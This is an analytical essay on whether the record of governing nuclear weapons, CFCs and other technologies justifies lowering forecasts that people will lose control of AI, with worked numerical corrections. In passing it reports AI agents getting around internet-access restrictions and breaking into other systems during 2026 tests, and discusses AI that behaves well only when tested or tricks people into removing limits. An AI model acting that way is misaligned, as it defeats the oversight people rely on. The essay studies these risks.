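In late 2022, most people who worried about AI thought that slowing it down was hopeless. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. She said they had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back over safety or ethical concerns. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

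Grace also argued that slowing down AI didn't require a world government or a universal treaty, because companies could agree in advance on when to pause, or researchers could refuse to do certain work. She thought people tended to treat any economic incentive to build AI as irresistible, when real incentives are limited and other concerns sometimes outweigh them. She gave no dates or probabilities, so we can only compare her general claim with what has happened since.

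At first the sceptics seemed to be right. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no major developer did. That September, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Such a promise is partly a company's forecast of its own behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, and news reports said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

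Several pauses then happened anyway. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after dropping its promise. In September, OpenAI halted more work on its most capable models when another agent got around a restriction on internet access, and it later shelved a planned release.

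Anthropic removed its written promise to pause but later paused anyway, so people were wrong to rely on the promise and also wrong to conclude from its removal that the company would never pause. The pauses support Grace's view that economic pressure can be resisted, but they were short, each company decided on its own, and they came after agents had already got into other people's systems. There has been nothing like the general slowdown requested in the open letter.

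On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Forecasters who expected American national policy to rely on voluntary promises have been right so far, unlike those who expected governments to ignore AI.

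### Have the rules prevented any harm?

Nobody has yet measured how much harm any of these rules prevented. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only two months. The incidents of 2026 happened despite the companies' own safety policies, so those policies were at least partly ineffective. The new laws show that forecasts of complete inaction were wrong. But a law can pass and then fail, as Britain's first asbestos rules did, so the passage of these laws doesn't show that people underestimated how well governance would work.

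The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, less than four years ago. By the 5% test used for nuclear weapons, that period without a disaster rules out only yearly risks above about 54%.

Of the four explanations, late technology best accounts for why the worst harm people feared from AI has not happened. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a system that could overpower humanity. Nobody knows yet whether that hazard was overstated. Governance has probably reduced some smaller risks, for example when developers limited access to models that are good at hacking, but there is no evidence that it has prevented a catastrophe. Luck may have helped limit the damage from the incidents of 2026. The break-ins were themselves harms, and governance failed to prevent them.

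## What does the record imply for forecasts about controlling advanced AI?

Some people think the history of dangerous technologies is a reason to worry less about AI. They argue that past forecasters underestimated how well governance would work, and that AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that mattered. They conclude that forecasts of the chance that people will lose control of AI are probably too high and should be lowered.

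The record only partly supports the claim that past forecasts were too pessimistic. Forecasters expected many more nuclear states than there are, and regulators somewhat overestimated the cost of pollution rules. But governments expected too much of the biological weapons treaty and early asbestos rules.

Where past forecasts were too gloomy, the right correction to AI forecasts depends on why. If forecasters habitually overstate hazards, their forecasts of harm from AI may be too high for the same reason, whether or not governance works. If earlier technologies arrived later than expected, that gives little reason to lower forecasts for AI, which has improved faster than most forecasters expected. If people were lucky, there is no reason to lower the forecasts, because past luck doesn't make future luck more likely.

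### How much does AI resemble the earlier technologies?

The table compares advanced AI with three technologies from the record.

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Gene splicing in the 1970s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Dozens of states able to build a bomb | A few large chemical companies and their customers | A small scientific field and its funders | A few leading companies, with many others months behind |
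| Visibility of harm | Obvious | Invisible, but instruments can measure it | Possibly hidden at first | Often visible, but a system may behave well only while people test it |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Chemical factories | Almost none | Advanced chips for training, but little for copying a finished model |
| Substitutes | An ally's protection, for some states | Good ones within a few years | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Narrower systems, for some uses |
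| Verification | Inspectors, satellites and test monitoring | Air samples | Oversight by funders | People can count chips but can't easily check what they run |
| Speed | Years to build a bomb, minutes to use it | Decades | Months for an experiment, perhaps weeks for an outbreak | New abilities within months; experts dispute how fast their use will spread |
| Chances to learn from failure | Many false alarms, but no war between nuclear powers that used the weapons | Many, because the damage built up slowly | Many small experiments | Many small failures, but perhaps only one large one |
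| Can it act against control? | No | No | Bacteria can spread and evolve but can't plan | To some extent, already |

Experts disagree about how much the bottleneck in chip production will help governments control AI. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives it as a reason to think governments could regulate AI, since only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that nuclear controls were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. Both views may be right, because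 a chip shortage can limit who trains the most powerful new models without stopping people from running copies of older ones.

The last row of the table shows the biggest difference. Uranium can't evade inspectors on its own, but AI agents got around restrictions during tests in 2026. The closest precedent for an AI that conceals what it is doing may be the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme, and governance did badly against them for seventeen years. Unlike the inspectors whom the Soviet Union kept out, AI developers can examine a model's internal workings and test it thousands of times.

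Researchers looking to history for lessons about AI often choose nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this. Critics object that the bomb is a single kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that even where the technologies differ, the comparison can give researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, show them which policies to avoid, and make ambitious proposals such as the Baruch Plan easier to discuss.

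Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

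These lessons are useful even if AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons. But one technology's success rate applies to another only if the causes of the success do too. Hatz's defence of the analogy is therefore a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to assume that forecasts about AI are too pessimistic by the same amount as nuclear forecasts were.

### Will AI spread slowly enough to govern?

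In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that AI does resemble earlier technologies. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of changing how organisations work. Electric power did little for American productivity for almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

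Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. If AI enters dangerous work this slowly, regulators will have time to see what goes wrong and respond.

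They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Engineers already limit what each program can access, build in automatic shut-offs, and monitor systems so that a person can step in when something looks wrong. Companies also have a commercial reason to take these precautions. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

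For AI accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. An accident at a power station mostly harms the country that allowed it, so governments had a reason to be careful and did not race each other to build unsafe reactors. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where a reckless race between countries is most likely.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, published a reply that objects to six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It argues that they judge the speed of adoption by the most cautious users, when it will depend on the boldest. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use a new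 model for its own research immediately.

The reply also rejects the idea that the outside world sets a firm limit on how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive within months, so slow learning may be a weakness of current AI that engineers can fix. The reply also questions why AI would stop improving at about the level of the best people, when exceptional people keep surpassing earlier records. It argues that superintelligence is a meaningful idea even if nobody can rank every kind of intelligence on one scale, just as a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person however we measure size.

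Their most important objection is to control without alignment. They agree that it can work while AI is about as capable as people, but ordinary computer security assumes an opponent with limited skill and resources. They compare a much more capable AI to a national intelligence agency. An organisation defending itself against such an agency can't rely on good passwords alone. It also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the other side, which corresponds to alignment in this comparison.

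They add that people should prepare even if the danger is decades away. Doctors who now face bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics wish that earlier generations had prescribed the drugs more carefully. (Their remaining objection, about risks that are hard to quantify, comes up below.)

One side counts the hours people spend using AI and the other counts the people who use it at all, so their adoption figures don't conflict. The risk of losing control depends more on what people let AI do than on how many people use it. The break-in of July 2026 happened during a developer's own tests, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented it. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks come mainly from deployment.

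In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply mostly "talks past us". The AI Futures authors think the main question is whether AI will learn to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters much less, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They say that controlling AI without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures authors would answer that a capable enough AI could persuade or trick people into removing those limits.

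*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, states the two sides' disagreement more clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if anyone builds and deploys such a system within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

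Both sides also accept that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often miss bad behaviour. They therefore disagree more about how long current control methods will keep working than about how well current AI behaves.

### What if there is no second try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a strong reason why past successes might not carry over to AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to take over the world, and will then have to trust those methods with AI strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, they argue, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair in space.

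Most of the successes in the record involved repeated correction. Governments signed a weak ozone treaty and then tightened it, and nuclear operators had fewer incidents after they learned from Chernobyl. Suppose each attempt at a safeguard has a 70% chance of working, independently of the others. A single attempt has a 30% chance of failing, but the chance that three attempts all fail is less than 3%. If past successes depended on second and third attempts, we can infer much less from them about how often people get things right the first time.

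One objection is that there may be no sharp line between AI too weak to take over and AI strong enough to do so. If AI improves gradually, a moderately capable system might try to escape and fail, which would give people a warning and something to study. The incidents of 2026 did this to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can use AI to detect deception by other AI and keep checking a system after its release.

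But lessons from weak systems help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways. A system that recognises a test could pass it and still behave badly later. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that the first serious failure would be fatal, but even a moderate chance of that makes technologies that allowed many second chances a poor guide to AI.

### Were the earlier technologies easy cases?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different doubt in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball only because of luck, since people can't uninvent a technology and rarely know what they are about to invent.

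Bostrom's best example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make. A real bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large and well-funded organisation can produce. But physicists didn't know how hard a bomb would be to make until they had done much of the research. Bostrom imagines that they had found a way to release nuclear energy by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would then have been almost useless, because governments would have had to stop every angry individual with access to simple materials.

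The ozone layer was nearly a real example. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that manufacturers could have developed compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, so there might have been a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists were ready to understand it. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because the industry happened to choose chlorine.

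A long run of successes can't rule out an uncontrollable technology. If people had controlled a hundred dangerous technologies without a single disaster, the record would still be compatible, by the 5% test used earlier for nuclear war, with a chance of up to 3% that the next one will be uncontrollable. Even that limit assumes that AI is typical of dangerous technologies, which the people who worry about it deny.

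Bostrom's argument is a good reason to doubt that past technologies are a fair sample, but it isn't direct evidence that forecasts about AI are too low. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and his argument doesn't show that AI is one. He also acknowledges that his main remedies, much closer surveillance of individuals and much stronger world government, could be dangerous themselves.

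### Technologies that people held back

Other writers think the usual record leaves out many successes. A machine that people decide not to build leaves little trace, so a history of famous inventions can make new technology look harder to stop than it is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discussed such cases of restraint in a 2022 essay, *Paths Untaken*. In a 2019 article on military AI, he drew the hopeful lessons from nuclear weapons that international norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. But he also warned that complex military AI will have accidents, and that requiring "meaningful human control" can't be relied on to prevent them.

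*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives further examples of societies holding back a technology without a world government or a police state. Western regulators have nearly eliminated trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Opposition from scientists and activists has also held back geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, though a British agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments. Most of the pauses in the essay have lasted about fifty years, so they are better evidence that a society could delay AI for decades than that it could stop AI permanently.

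According to the essay, preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Advanced research tends to cluster in a few cities, and if regulators shut it down there, it usually doesn't move elsewhere. But once a technology exists, other countries can copy it. If this is true of AI, governments would find it easier to stop companies from building a more powerful model than to recall one that anyone can download.

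These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Nuclear power was already losing customers before most of the strict rules, and drug companies can usually test a vaccine without infecting anyone on purpose. AI companies expect much larger profits, and governments also expect military advantages. Restraint can also do harm, since trials with deliberate infection might have produced some vaccines sooner.

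Narayanan and Kapoor think trying to restrict access to AI would be a mistake. Nuclear controls required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Because rivals can catch up in AI within months, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that governments enforcing restrictions would need increasingly intrusive powers over what people may build and publish. They prefer what they call resilience, or improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, people responded effectively with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

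The AI Futures Project answers that this won't help if the AI defending the hospitals is itself misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up that the American government has a poor record on resilience, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Their hopeful forecast therefore depends partly on the government becoming better at ordinary policymaking.

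### Are the forecasts good enough to correct?

Some critics think forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to be worth correcting. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't justify burdensome restrictions with a number nobody can explain. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the probabilities as guesses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

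A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a probability below 1%. She could greatly exaggerate the risk of very rare disasters and still score almost perfectly. They calculate that if she and a perfect forecaster answered different questions, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the perfect one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, each would need roughly 100,000, which is still more than anyone makes.

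The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war have a similar weakness, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a less speculative risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also cites early March 2020, when some people doubted that Covid-19 would become a disaster because very bad outcomes are rare. Others looked at how fast the virus was spreading and were right to prepare. Its main point is that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

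That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore it, since they support policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as requiring companies to report incidents. But their argument also undermines the use of history to lower the forecasts. If no past cases are similar enough for us to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from them, we can't use them to work out how much to lower someone else's estimate either.

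### A worked correction

Suppose someone decides to make the correction anyway. She starts with a 10% forecast that people will lose control of AI, and she believes that similar forecasts in the past were too high by a factor of 1.7. The factor is invented, but it is close to the 1.5 by which Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years. If AI were exactly like the earlier cases, the corrected forecast would be 10% ÷ 1.7, or about 5.9%. She gives this figure a weight *w* for how far she trusts the analogy, and gives the original forecast the remaining weight:

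corrected forecast = *w* × 5.9% + (1 − *w*) × 10%.

A weight of 0.2 gives 9.2%, and a weight of 0.8 gives 6.7%. So the correction can be trivial or can remove a third of the risk, depending on a weight that she has to choose by judgement. Other assumptions also change the result:

| Assumption | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts were 1.7 times too high | 9.2% | 6.7% |
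| Past forecasts were 4 times too high, like Beaton's list of 32 nuclear states | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Past forecasters overestimated only the chance that nobody would act, by a factor of 1.7 | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Past forecasts were 1.7 times too high, but if AI is different, the forecast is 1.7 times too low | 14.8% | 8.1% |

Correcting a forecast only for sleepwalk bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance that nobody acts, has a small effect because acting doesn't remove all the danger. Suppose there is a 25% chance that nobody acts, and that disaster is 25% likely if nobody acts and 5% likely if people do. The overall risk is then 10%. Dividing the chance of inaction by 1.7 lowers the overall risk only to 7.9%, even for a forecaster who trusts the analogy completely. Sleepwalk bias alone wouldn't justify a larger correction in this example.

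The formula also assumes that the original forecast is right if the analogy with earlier technologies fails, but the forecast could be too low in that case. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so they might also have underestimated how hard it will be to control. If the right figure when the analogy fails is 1.7 times the forecast, the correction lowers the forecast only when the weight on the analogy is above about 0.63.

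A weight of 0.8 may be too high even if she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will remain a normal technology for as long as the forecast covers, because most of the danger may lie in the other 20%. Suppose the chance of losing control is 1% if AI remains normal and 46% if it doesn't, which again makes 10% overall. The history of normal technologies is evidence only about the 1%, and dividing that 1% by 1.7 lowers the total to 9.7%. She can therefore have almost no reason to change her forecast even if she is fairly confident that AI resembles earlier technologies.

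Before lowering a forecaster's estimate of AI risk in light of the record, a reader should check whether the forecaster has already accounted for it, because a second adjustment would count the same evidence twice. Superforecasters commonly start from base rates, and some participants in the 2022 tournament said they expected regulation to reduce the risk.

### What happens if people rely on the correction?

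Even an accurate correction for past forecasting errors can become wrong once people act on the corrected forecast. When people's responses to a past forecast made it less accurate, the size of its error depended on how seriously they took it.

Suppose that governments and companies do more about AI when experts sound more worried, so that the true risk is 11% minus half the figure the experts announce. If they announce 10%, the true risk is 6%, and a historian could later conclude that such forecasts are about 1.7 times the true risk. If the experts accept this correction and announce 6%, governments and companies do less and the true risk rises to 8%, so the corrected forecast is too low. Only an announcement of about 7.3% would be accurate.

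In this example, the world is safer when experts announce 10% than when they announce the accurate figure. That isn't a good reason to exaggerate, because people who notice will pay less attention to the next warning. Experts would do better to publish two estimates of the risk, one assuming current efforts continue and one assuming people relax them. A government could then accept that the most alarming forecasts are too high without concluding that it can cut the work that keeps the risk down.
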